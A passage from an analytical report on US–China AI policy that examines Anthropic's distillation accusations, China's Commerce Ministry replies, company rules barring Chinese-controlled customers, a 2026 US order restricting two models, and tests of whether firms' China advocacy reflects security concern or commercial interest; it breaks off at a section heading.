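Anthropic used its February accusation to defend export controls. It argued that the controls preserve an American advantage and that distillation lets Chinese developers close the gap by other means. According to Anthropic, people unaware of the distillation mistake Chinese progress for proof that the controls have failed. Anthropic added that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, so restricting chips also restricts distillation.

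The last step is only partly convincing. A Chinese developer needs chips to train on Claude's answers, but not to produce them, because Claude does not run on the developer's computers. Anthropic itself complains that distillation gives competitors powerful capabilities at a fraction of the usual cost. If so, distillation makes a chip shortage less of a handicap. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026) warned that distillation could undercut the chip controls. Protecting the models better would address that problem more directly than tightening limits on chips.

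But chips still matter to the companies accused of distillation. Moonshot normally releases a major model every six months. It expects the interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, The Business Times reported.

Anthropic's argument is also hard to prove wrong. On this argument, chip controls are working if Chinese models fall behind, and if the models catch up, Chinese developers must be copying and the controls should be tighter. Anthropic may be right in both cases, but a Chinese official could reasonably wonder what Chinese achievement would persuade the company to support looser controls. The request for chip controls is more revealing than the complaint about fraudulent accounts, which any company might make, because the request concerns what the United States should do to China as a whole.

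### The Commerce Ministry's two replies

On 18 July, two days after K3 came out, Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin spoke at a governance meeting held with the World AI Conference in Shanghai. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Attends the High-Level Meeting* (2026), he repeated Xi Jinping's call for countries to take a people-centred approach, develop AI for good and build a "just and equitable" system of governance. He spoke four days before the charge against Moonshot, so he was not replying to it, but the Commerce Ministry's replies also appealed to fairness.

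The first objection came on 27 July, in the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). The spokesperson said Washington was politicizing technology trade and smearing Chinese companies. They said the accusations had no evidence or legal basis, applied a double standard and amounted to "hegemonic behavior in the AI sphere". The spokesperson credited Chinese progress to years of basic research, self-reliance and open cooperation, and said American officials had ignored how soon Chinese models followed American ones and that some already led the world.

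The spokesperson then claimed that many American companies had distilled Chinese models for their own research and training. American businesses opposed the threatened sanctions. Nearly 200 start-ups had asked Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open-source models, and some large multinationals had said distillation was widely used. The ministry threatened "all measures necessary" to defend Chinese interests, but also asked the United States to honour what the two presidents had agreed and to strengthen dialogue on AI.

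The second reply, on 9 September, answered the security agencies. The Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026) called distillation a neutral method by which models learn from one another and which helps developing countries share in AI's benefits. It argued that China offers its open-source models to everyone, and that American companies' own research reports disclose extensive distillation of those models. It concluded that the United States was smearing a common practice by calling it an attack.

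The ministry also accused Washington of protecting a monopoly in computing power and data. It argued that the United States was "tying the interests of certain companies and capital to national security" by issuing the charge through security agencies. It complained that some American companies abuse their market position by imposing unfair terms on users, such as broad geographic restrictions, and it suspected that the accusations were meant to endorse those terms. It said China would take countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese developers. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited Chinese AI to self-reliance and, in the paraphrase given by The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, told Washington to stop its "unfounded accusations and smears".

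The ministry's case is strong against the claim that all distillation is theft, but Anthropic and Kratsios objected to covert use on a large scale. Anthropic had already described distillation as a legitimate method that frontier developers use on their own models, and Kratsios had praised its "vital role" in open innovation. The ministry's comparison with American companies also leaves out permission. Developers of open-weight models often publish them under permissive licences, whereas Anthropic had closed its service to the companies it accused. The ministry did not specifically deny that Chinese developers had used the accounts. In September it attacked the terms as unfair, which does not show that nobody broke them.

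The short interval between American and Chinese releases is also weak evidence of independent work, because a developer that trains on a rival's answers could follow quickly too. The ministry's complaint about the evidence was stronger, because the public had only the accusers' descriptions of their records.

### The copyright objection

American developers trained their models on other people's books, articles and images, often without asking. CyberScoop pointed out that the companies the advisory is meant to protect face lawsuits over this from artists, authors and media organisations. Ding raised the same objection, citing Anthropic's book-piracy settlement.

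The companies answer that training on published work is lawful. In OpenAI's 2025 submission, Lehane argued that such training is fair use, the American legal exception for certain unlicensed uses of copyrighted work, because models learn patterns from the works to create something new and do not reproduce them for the public. Anthropic complains that competitors used fraudulent accounts to obtain capabilities it had refused to sell them, and it distinguishes this from ordinary distillation.

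The accused could also use the first answer, because a developer that trains on Claude's outputs is learning patterns from someone else's work. That leaves the complaints about deception and unfair competition. Anthropic's complaint about deception is valid, though its own settlement also concerned how it had obtained training material. Authors who fear that AI will replace them make a similar complaint about competition. The objection therefore weakens the accusation of "theft" more than the claim that Chinese developers broke the terms of service.

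American AI companies took their complaint to Congress and the White House and won the support of three security agencies, whereas American authors went to court. This difference in treatment gives the ministry's charge of a double standard some merit, even if every allegation about the accounts is true.

### From a company's complaint to a government's position

The White House memo came two months after Anthropic's post, and the joint advisory followed about five months later. Anthropic and Kratsios both wrote of "industrial-scale" campaigns, and the State Department named the same three Chinese companies as Anthropic. These similarities suggest that the US companies influenced the government. But the government had its own suspicions well before then. Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service in 2024,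 and David Sacks claimed "substantial evidence" of distillation when R1 came out, as Just Security recounts. The US companies probably supplied much of the detail for an accusation that officials were already inclined to believe.

After April 2026 a Chinese official could no longer dismiss the accusation as only a company's grievance. The US government had adopted it, so the official could correctly attribute it to the state. But months of threats had put no Chinese developer on the Entity List, so the official would have been wrong to conclude that the companies could also get whatever penalties they wanted.

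The ministry's September statement is evidence about attribution because the ministry recognised a commercial motive but did not find it reassuring. It described a government using its security agencies to protect particular companies' profits. An official who believed this would not apply the worked example's discount for commercial motive. But the ministry was arguing in public, and it suited Beijing to make this case whatever officials privately thought.

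Both of the ministry's replies were to American officials and came at least five months after Anthropic's post, so they are better evidence of how Beijing reacted to the US government than of how it would have reacted to the company alone. The September reply threatened countermeasures but also offered "constructive and professional" discussions through the AI dialogue that the two presidents had agreed to hold.

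## Barring Chinese-controlled companies from American AI services

The companies that Anthropic accused of distillation were not allowed to use Claude. A developer loses money when it turns customers away, so its rules about who may buy its models are better evidence of its beliefs about China than its statements to US policymakers are.

### From location to ownership

OpenAI has never offered ChatGPT in China. In July 2024 it began blocking Chinese traffic to its API, which developers use to build a model into their own software. Both restrictions depended on where the user was, so a Chinese company could still become a customer through an office in a country that OpenAI served.

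Anthropic had a similar rule until 4 September 2025, when its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to organisations controlled from a country where the company does not sell Claude, such as China, "regardless of where they operate". The ban covers any entity if companies based in those countries own more than 50% of it, directly or indirectly. It took effect immediately and also applies to Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*.

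Anthropic's main reason was that authoritarian governments can legally compel companies to share data or help intelligence services. It feared that foreign subsidiaries would use Claude to build products that served an adversary's armed forces. It also mentioned distillation and the possibility that these companies would use its models to compete with "trusted technology companies" from the United States and its allies. In the announcement, Anthropic repeated its support for export controls and ended by urging AI companies to ensure that the technology serves "US and allied strategic interests". Anthropic had thus explicitly tied its sales policy to American strategy, so Chinese officials did not have to infer the connection.

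The rule also helped Anthropic lobby. That December, Chhabra told senators that AI companies have a responsibility to put American national security first. He pointed out that Anthropic was the only frontier developer to exclude majority Chinese-owned companies wherever they were based.

### Why ownership says more than location

A developer may stay out of a country for many innocent reasons. It may doubt that it can enforce its terms there, or want to avoid local laws on data and censorship. China blocks ChatGPT, so OpenAI gave up little by not offering it there.

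Those reasons do not explain a refusal to serve a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, which has to obey Singapore's laws. If an American company bought that subsidiary, Anthropic could serve the same staff in the same office, so Anthropic is treating the owner's nationality as the risk.

A Chinese-controlled subsidiary cannot earn an exemption by behaving well. Anthropic argued that companies under governments like China's find it hard to resist pressure, whatever their employees want. Conduct matters more for everyone else. In its *Usage Policy* (2026), Anthropic explains that it focuses on how people use Claude and does not rule out any industry as such.

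Anthropic can reply that its rule depends on which government can compel a company, not on anyone's ethnicity or passport, and China's intelligence law gives it real grounds for concern. American chip controls already treat the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies in a similar way. But Beijing can more easily attribute the rule to the American state when a private company chooses much the same test for its models as the government uses for chips.

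### OpenAI, Google and Microsoft

The other large developers did not follow. In July 2026 the *Financial Times* found that OpenAI and Google were supplying AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, as reported in The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (2026). The Pentagon lists all three parent companies among firms it accuses of ties to the Chinese military, and Alibaba is challenging its listing in court. The sales were legal because US rules restricted access from China but did not broadly cover the listed companies' foreign subsidiaries.

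OpenAI defended its sales, telling the newspaper that it allows some Chinese-owned companies to use its models where it can enforce safeguards and watch for misuse, and that "we don't think nationality alone should decide access". It had cut off users linked to Alibaba the month before on suspicion of distillation and had informed the US government, according to InternetUA's *Дочірні структури китайських техгігантів мали доступ до моделей OpenAI та Google* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the investigation. Google, whose terms also forbid distillation, conceded that geographic limits are easy to get around.

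Microsoft does not appear to have announced an ownership rule either. Its Azure cloud was reportedly one of the ways Chinese companies accessed Claude.

OpenAI has since tightened its rules but has not adopted an ownership test. Since 20 November, it has required outside services that connect users directly to its models to pass a review, meet its safeguard requirements and investigate suspected violations, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026).

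| Rule | Customer in Shanghai | Singapore company with a Chinese majority owner | British citizen in London |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Barred | Allowed in some cases | Allowed |
| Google, July 2026 | Not served | Allowed, if it does not distil | Allowed |
| Anthropic, since September 2025 | Barred | Barred | Allowed |
| US government order, 12–30 June 2026, for two Anthropic models | Barred | Barred, unless the user is American | Barred |

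OpenAI's sales are hard to reconcile with its 2025 proposal to deny China access to "democratic" AI systems. Its sales policy is more lenient than Anthropic's, even though its submission was more hostile. An observer who judges the companies by their actions would conclude that Anthropic is more determined to keep AI from China, and that much of OpenAI's language was meant for Washington.

### What the lost revenue shows

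An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that the rule would cost the company revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars" (Free Malaysia Today, *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*, 2025). The company's own estimate was small beside the $13 billion it raised from investors the same week, but Anthropic loses the revenue every year the rule stands, so it is what Quek calls an instalment cost. Anthropic's valuation has since risen from $183 billion to $965 billion, so the sales it is turning down have probably grown too.

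The cost makes it hard to dismiss Anthropic's warnings about China as rhetoric aimed at Washington, but it doesn't reveal the motive behind them. A company would accept the loss if it sincerely feared Chinese military use of Claude, or if it was simply hostile to China. It might also accept the loss to weaken its rivals.

The scope of the rule is better evidence of Anthropic's motive. Anthropic could have barred only AI developers and kept selling to Chinese-owned banks and car makers, which would have hampered its competitors and lost it less revenue. It also excluded companies from Iran and North Korea, which pose no commercial threat to it. Both choices fit a security motive better than a purely commercial one, although Anthropic listed competition among its reasons.

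But a sincere motive may not reassure Beijing. An official there who believed Anthropic completely would learn that one of the most safety-conscious American developers sees every Chinese-controlled company as a possible tool of an enemy state.

The rule also makes Anthropic's safety disclosures less useful in China. People there are ineligible to use Claude, so a Chinese laboratory that reads a system card cannot test the model itself without breaking Anthropic's terms. It has to rely on what Anthropic and evaluators elsewhere report. OpenAI's location rule creates the same problem inside China, but a Chinese company with a Singapore office may be able to run its own tests on GPT.

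### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched Fable 5. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut off both models for all its customers, including Americans.

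The government cited national security without giving details. According to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*, Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass the safeguard that stopped people from using Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities. The company called the order a "misunderstanding". According to LBC, it argued that rival models were about as good at finding minor bugs and pointed out that it had worked with the government on safety before the launch.

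The government relaxed the ban in stages. On 26 June Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of the company's strongest cybersecurity model to trusted partners. On 30 June it announced that the administration had lifted the controls on both models. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported this in a few neutral sentences in *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

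In one respect, the order set Anthropic apart from the American government. Anthropic had not asked for it and publicly disagreed with it, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk that March. The order also excluded different people from those covered by Anthropic's own rule. Anthropic's rule would let a Chinese citizen living in London use Claude but shut out a British company with a Chinese majority owner, while the government's order shut out all foreigners, whoever employed them. These differences would have given an official in Beijing who thought that Anthropic steered American policy reason to reconsider.

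An official who thought Washington steered the companies would have felt vindicated. A single letter led Anthropic to withdraw its best models within hours. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request, and Altman told staff that officials would approve customers one by one, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*. A Chinese-owned company denied access could no longer be sure whether OpenAI or the US government had turned it down.

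The order also gave Beijing a reply to Anthropic's main argument for the ownership rule. Anthropic excludes Chinese-controlled companies because their government can compel them to act against their wishes, and the US government had now done this to Anthropic. American law gives companies better means of resisting, as Anthropic's court fight with the Pentagon shows, but the difference may look small from abroad.

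The order is mixed evidence about the United States. It shows that the government will take a powerful model off the market when it doubts the safeguards, even when that hurts a leading American company. But the order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that Washington thought the model too dangerous for foreigners but safe enough for its own citizens, which is close to what a government worried about American dominance would fear.

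### How allied countries took the order

The order made no exception for allies. Twenty-two other countries and the European Union have joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to exclude China from AI supply chains, but for almost three weeks the order barred their citizens from the two models on the same terms as Chinese citizens. Jacob Helberg, the US undersecretary of state for economic affairs, who leads Pax Silica, defended the order a month after it was issued, in an interview for Seth (2026), *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep*. He described it as a way to prevent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure in the United States and allied countries.

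There is little public evidence of how allied governments reacted, but the press in friendly countries was critical or at least uneasy. Germany's international broadcaster ran the headline *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* (Martin, 2026), and a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates, the first partner in OpenAI for Countries, described swift opposition to an abrupt change of policy (Combs, 2026, *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire*). Allied customers had learned that they could suddenly lose access to an American model, which makes it harder to recruit them into a coalition based on shared access to American AI, such as the one Amodei proposes.

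### Chinese customers and staff

In July 2026, ten months after Anthropic introduced the ownership rule, the *Financial Times* reported that large Chinese companies, including Ant Group and ByteDance, had kept using Claude through foreign subsidiaries, cloud providers and disguised locations. Anthropic was evidently still receiving some of the revenue it had expected to lose. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*, Anthropic responded by expanding its detection systems and closing accounts around the world, but admitted that the ban was hard to enforce.

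That October Anthropic restated the rule more explicitly, in what it called a clarification. Since 12 November its policy has excluded any entity that is incorporated or based in an unsupported region, or that is controlled or majority-owned by people or organisations there. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that some users described losing their accounts after verifying their identity with a Chinese passport, while others could still use Claude. If Anthropic did close accounts because of passports, it went further than its written rule, which depends on residence and corporate control.

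Other customers turned to Chinese models. Free Malaysia Today says the absence of ChatGPT and other OpenAI products spurred the growth of models from companies such as Alibaba and Baidu. Beijing's own barriers to foreign chatbots protected the same companies, so American restrictions explain only part of that growth. Continued demand for Claude at Ant and ByteDance suggests that domestic models had not fully replaced it by mid-2026.

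At least one Chinese employee left Anthropic partly because of its stance. Yao Shunyu, a researcher who had worked on Claude, announced in October 2025 that he had moved to Google DeepMind. He attributed about 40% of his decision to what he called Anthropic's anti-China statements. He objected to the company's language rather than specifically to the ownership rule, but Anthropic had described China as an adversarial nation when it announced the rule a few weeks earlier. That Yao moved to another American developer suggests he blamed Anthropic and not American AI companies in general.

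## Testing whether the advocacy reflects security concern or commercial interest

An official in Beijing can discount what an American company says about China on the mere suspicion of a commercial motive. But whether the suspicion is correct affects what China could do about the advocacy. A company that sincerely fears Chinese AI might soften if Chinese developers published convincing safety tests or kept their models out of the army, while one that mainly wants weaker competitors would keep asking for restrictions as long as those developers remained competitive.

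### Bootleggers and Baptists

Both motives can be present at once. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), by the economist Yandle, uses the example of laws that closed American bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws for moral reasons, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because the laws shut down their competition. When Yandle reviewed regulations for the federal government, he was surprised to find that some industry representatives feared he would succeed in removing costly rules. Those rules protected them from rivals, but the public saw only the moral purpose.

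Export controls fit this pattern. Someone who fears a Chinese army with powerful AI and a company that competes with DeepSeek will both want them. Yandle's two motives belonged to different groups, but one chief executive can have both. Anthropic has also told investors how valuable a lead can be. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes a pitch deck in which the company predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

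A later paper, *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), applied Yandle's theory to its author's own years in government. It found the pattern everywhere, but the winning moral argument varied greatly between administrations. The China argument has been unusually durable, helping to justify chip controls under Joe Biden and deregulation under Donald Trump.

Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws against Sunday liquor sales, so support for those laws could not show which group a person belonged to. Support for a crackdown on illegal liquor would have shown this, because only the Baptists would have welcomed it. Similarly, to learn anything about an AI company's motives, an observer needs cases in which security concern and commercial interest would lead the company to take different positions.

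### The China argument from 2017 to 2025

In 2017, the year China set its 2030 goal for AI, Sam Altman began telling US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", a crash programme to build artificial general intelligence, and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in public money to keep up. When asked for a source, he replied, "I've heard things." An official who looked into the claim concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". This account comes from an investigation by *The New Yorker*, as summarised in Landymore's *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan*, which says the official thought Altman had made it all up. The official's quoted words describe how Altman used the claim but don't establish whether he believed it.

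Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Facebook is now called Meta, cited Chinese competition as an argument against regulation the following year. He was testifying to the Senate after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused Facebook users' data. When a senator asked what kind of regulation would not help, he chose facial recognition. He accepted that companies should get special consent for it, but said Americans had to be free to innovate "or else we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". The warning was self-serving, since Facebook had been expected to unveil a device with facial recognition two weeks later, according to VentureBeat's *Mark Zuckerberg is betting AI will address Facebook's biggest problems*. But it was also fairly accurate. The Chinese company Face++ had beaten Google, Facebook and Microsoft in a computer-vision contest the year before.

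Defence suppliers used China to argue for government spending. Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale received a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, Transformer reports. On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, Wang bought a full page in *The Washington Post* to tell the new president that "America must win the AI war". The advertisement linked to a five-point plan that called for the government to invest more in AI (Albergotti, 2025, *Scale AI CEO to Trump*). Wang ended the accompanying letter by offering Scale as a partner to the administration. But he also wanted the government's standards institute to develop ways of testing AI systems, so he did not oppose all regulation. That June, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale and hired Wang to work on "superintelligence"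 (O'Brien, 2025, *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion*).

The argument had meanwhile reached state politics. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test their most powerful AI models for safety before release. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill, saying it would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 the American Edge Project, a lobbying group funded by Meta, ran advertisements about the race with China, and its chief executive warned that a patchwork of state laws would let China surge ahead. The House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation that May, but Congress did not enact it. In August Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a political fund, Leading the Future, which raised over $100 million. One of its stated aims was to oppose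 policies that would help China gain "global AI superiority".

Most of this history comes from a Transformer article that draws on a then-forthcoming paper its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell. Transformer discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, has close links with Anthropic. The article also criticises Anthropic, but readers should know about this connection before accepting its comparisons between companies.

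In a 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Ó hÉigeartaigh made the stronger claim that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). China's AI+ Initiative, its main plan for the technology, does not mention artificial general intelligence, and the five-year plan of March 2026 includes only a promise to "explore development paths" towards it. However, the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build it. Ó hÉigeartaigh also accepts, in a passage quoted by Amadori and colleagues, that a leader in AI might plausibly gain a lasting advantage at some point, but he rejects the claim that China is already racing for it.

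Even if the "AI cold war" is a fiction, American executives might sincerely believe in it, and they did not spread the idea alone. A literature review by He and Heeks found that state actors and policy commentators largely drove it because they saw AI as a matter of national security. The emphasis on what technology firms and defence contractors stood to gain came from the idea's critics.

### Five tests applied to the companies

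Motives are private, but these questions have answers that outsiders can observe:

1. Does the position cost the company money?
2. Does the company keep the position when its commercial circumstances change?
3. Do companies with opposite interests take opposite sides?
4. Does the company accept limits on itself?
5. Do its requests go further than the stated threat requires?

| Test | Anthropic | OpenAI | Nvidia | Meta and Andreessen Horowitz |
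|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Yes for its ban on Chinese-controlled customers; little for chip controls | Little: China already blocks ChatGPT, and OpenAI sold to Chinese-owned companies in Singapore | None: it wants to sell chips to China | None visible: they used China to oppose rules that would cost AI companies money |
| Changed circumstances | Not tested: restrictions on Chinese rivals have always suited it | Poor: it considered foreign bidders in 2017, asked to shut China out in 2025 and supplied Chinese subsidiaries in 2026 | Not tested: sales to China have always suited it | Poor for Meta: Zuckerberg courted Beijing in 2016 and warned of Chinese competitors in 2018 |
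| Opposite sides | Sells no chips; wants tighter controls | Sells no chips; asked for controls in 2025 | Sells chips; wants looser controls | Meta gives away model weights and opposed limits on exporting them |
| Limits on itself | Yes: outside evaluators, a legal speed limit, restrictions on military use | Mixed: it publishes safeguards and endorsed a slowdown, but fought state laws | None volunteered; it designed the H20 chip to satisfy the law | No: they campaigned against a testing bill or state laws |
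| Requests beyond the threat | Partly: it would keep chip controls even during a joint slowdown | Yes: copyright and state regulation | Hard to apply, because it asks for fewer restrictions | Yes: the threat from China does not explain opposition to safety tests |

### Cost and changed circumstances

The revenue Anthropic loses through its ownership rule is good evidence that it isn't seeking quick profit. It is weaker evidence against a long-term commercial motive, especially since Anthropic once told investors that an early lead would last. Spending on advertisements and political donations doesn't help distinguish security concern from commercial interest, because a company interested only in profit would also pay for them.

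Chip controls cost Anthropic much less than its ban on Chinese-controlled customers does. The Cairo Review puts the damage from the controls at hundreds of billions of dollars and says it falls on companies that make chips or chipmaking equipment, such as Nvidia, AMD and ASML. Anthropic is asking other companies to bear most of the cost of a policy that also holds back its rivals. The ban is therefore better evidence of Anthropic's sincerity than its lobbying is. But a company can profit from a policy and still be right about it, so Nvidia's gains from selling to China do not prove that it is indifferent to security.

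A change in commercial circumstances should be more revealing, because a company that took a position for profit should drop it when it is no longer profitable. OpenAI does badly on this test. Landymore reports that in 2017, the year Altman was warning about a Chinese crash programme, Brockman proposed playing powers such as China and Russia against each other, perhaps by starting a bidding war for OpenAI's technology. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, described the idea as a "prisoner's dilemma" in which every nation would have to fund the company. OpenAI dropped the plan after some employees threatened to quit. An abandoned idea is weaker evidence than a sale, and people can change their minds in eight years, but OpenAI's leaders were considering China as a source of money while using it to alarm US officials.

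Meta also changed its position. Two years before Zuckerberg warned the Senate about Chinese competitors, he jogged around Tiananmen Square in what Transformer describes as a stunt to court the Chinese government. Tech Policy Press' *Former Exec Sarah Wynn-Williams Testifies on Facebook's Courtship of China* records a 2025 hearing at which one senator alleged that Zuckerberg had worked "hand in glove" with the Communist Party for years and built censorship tools for it. The senator's claim is an accusation rather than a finding, but the public courtship is enough to suggest that Meta's view of China depended on what it wanted at the time.

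Amodei changed his mind too. According to the Cairo Review, he warned in 2017 that a US–China race could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". He has since founded Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, but those developers have also become far more capable, so either commercial interest or security concern could explain the change. Anthropic's commercial interest in restricting Chinese rivals has never reversed, as it would if, for example, chip controls began to raise the price of its own computing power.

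Amodei kept opposing chip sales to China after the political circumstances changed. In September 2025, as the Trump administration prepared to let Nvidia and AMD sell chips there in return for 15% of the revenue, he said that such sales were "mortgaging our future as a country", according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). A company that cared only about pleasing the government would have kept quiet. NonZero Newsletter judges Amodei's hawkishness more ideological and less opportunistic than Altman's, and this persistence may be part of the reason. But opposing the sales still served Anthropic's commercial interest as well as his ideology.

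### What opposite positions reveal

Companies' positions on chip sales largely follow what they sell. Nvidia, a chipmaker, wants looser controls, while Anthropic, an AI developer, wants tighter ones. If companies judged the sales on security grounds alone, one would expect chipmakers to disagree among themselves, and AI developers too. Lisa Su, chief executive of the chipmaker AMD, is a partial exception to the pattern. At the event where Amodei spoke, she said that the most advanced chips should remain under control, though she also thought it good to get American technology "out into the world".

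This pattern is good evidence that commercial interest influences the industry's positions as a whole, but poor evidence about any one company. Selling chips may persuade people at Nvidia that the sales are harmless, or people who already think so may be happier working there. At Anthropic, some of the beliefs predate the business. Its founders were researchers who left OpenAI because its pace alarmed them, and early money came from donors worried about catastrophic risks from AI. The Cairo Review points out that Open Philanthropy, founded by one of those donors, also funded the research centre CSET, whose former staff helped design the chip controls. Critics can reasonably object to that network's influence, but the network was arguing for the controls before Anthropic had much of a business to protect.

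### Limits on themselves and the Pentagon dispute

A company that uses China only as an excuse to avoid regulation can be expected to resist limits on its own work. Andreessen Horowitz resisted SB 1047, and the Meta-funded group resisted state laws. Anthropic has opened itself to outside evaluators and proposed a law that would limit how fast companies let AI improve itself. OpenAI is harder to place, because Altman endorsed Amodei's call to slow down a year after Brockman helped launch a fund with a "pro-AI agenda". Anthropic's willingness to accept limits distinguishes it from the companies that want to avoid regulation, but it is weaker evidence that its requests concerning China are disinterested, because strict rules can also burden smaller competitors, as Yandle would have expected.

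Of the limits Anthropic has insisted on, those it sought from the Pentagon have hurt it most. According to The Next Web, the dispute began when the company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported that the ruling still stood in mid-November.

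The dispute shows that Anthropic will defy the US government over a principle, at the risk of losing military business. A company that merely acted for the American state, or that put government contracts first, would not have done this. A Chinese official deciding how far to attribute Anthropic's words to Washington should give the dispute serious weight.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons reveals almost nothing about its motives towards Chinese competitors. The surveillance restriction would protect Americans, and neither restriction would help a Chinese company buy chips or use Claude. Anthropic could oppose the Pentagon on principle and still want DeepSeek to fall behind for commercial reasons. The weapons restriction might reassure Beijing a little, but only if the American government accepted it. Instead, Chinese officials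 saw the government punish Anthropic for requesting these limits, which could alarm them more than the company's principles reassure them.

### Requests and stated threats

Comparing a request with the threat used to justify it is most useful when the two are barely related. OpenAI cited China in asking for the right to train on copyrighted work, and opponents of SB 1047 cited it in opposing safety tests. They could reply that any rule that slows American companies helps China, but *Mutually Assured Deregulation* finds this argument weak even on security grounds. The performance gap between American and Chinese models had shrunk from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so a little extra speed would not create a lasting lead. Abandoning safeguards, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, would also make dangerous capabilities easier for America's adversaries to obtain. A company worried mainly about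 China would at least want to keep the safeguards that protect Americans from Chinese attacks.

Anthropic's requests match the threat it describes more closely, so whether they go too far depends on how broadly one defines that threat. If the threat is the Chinese army, the Cairo Review considers the restrictions too broad, arguing that China's leading developers are civilian companies with few or no military links. It also doubts that any military-linked company would send sensitive work to a data centre abroad, a route Anthropic wants closed. The army's purchases of DeepSeek models weaken the first objection. If the threat is that an authoritarian government might lead in AI at all, restricting every Chinese developer makes sense, but the same reasoning would justify almost any measure that kept China behind.

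Anthropic has not always exaggerated Chinese capabilities. In May 2025 Clark called DeepSeek over-hyped and said it was not a threat, which fits poorly with an aim of alarming Congress. He added that with "arbitrarily large amounts of compute" the company "might become a closer competitor". This supported the case for chip controls without exaggerating the present danger. Either a national security official or a business rival could have made the same point.

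## What Chinese officials and state media have said in reply

A Chinese official who thought Anthropic mainly wanted weaker competitors could give its warnings little weight as evidence of what the United States intends. Some Chinese newspapers have said this is the company's motive. Others describe the company as part of an American effort to contain China, and a few articles make both arguments. The sources range from Foreign Ministry spokespeople to anonymous commentators, so an analyst first has to decide how far each speaks for the government.

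### Who speaks with what authority

Foreign Ministry spokespeople have the most authority. They take questions every working day, according to the Shanghai news site SHINE. Their answers show what position Beijing is willing to defend in public but reveal less about its priorities, because reporters choose many of the topics.

Some social media accounts rank just below the ministries, including Yuyuantantian, which is affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) describes it as a frequent channel for official thinking. The government can later drop detailed demands posted there without embarrassing a minister, so the posts are better evidence of what officials are considering than of what they have decided.

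*Science and Technology Daily* is the science ministry's newspaper, and Xi Jinping sent it a congratulatory letter on its 40th anniversary. *Global Times* is a tabloid published by *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper. Its editorials show which arguments the authorities will tolerate, and when a more senior outlet reprints one, that suggests somewhat wider approval.

The choice of experts in these articles mostly shows which explanations editors want readers to hear. For example, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University faulted both governments in essays for foreign readers, but *Global Times* went to Xiao for criticism of an American executive.

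### The Foreign Ministry's answers

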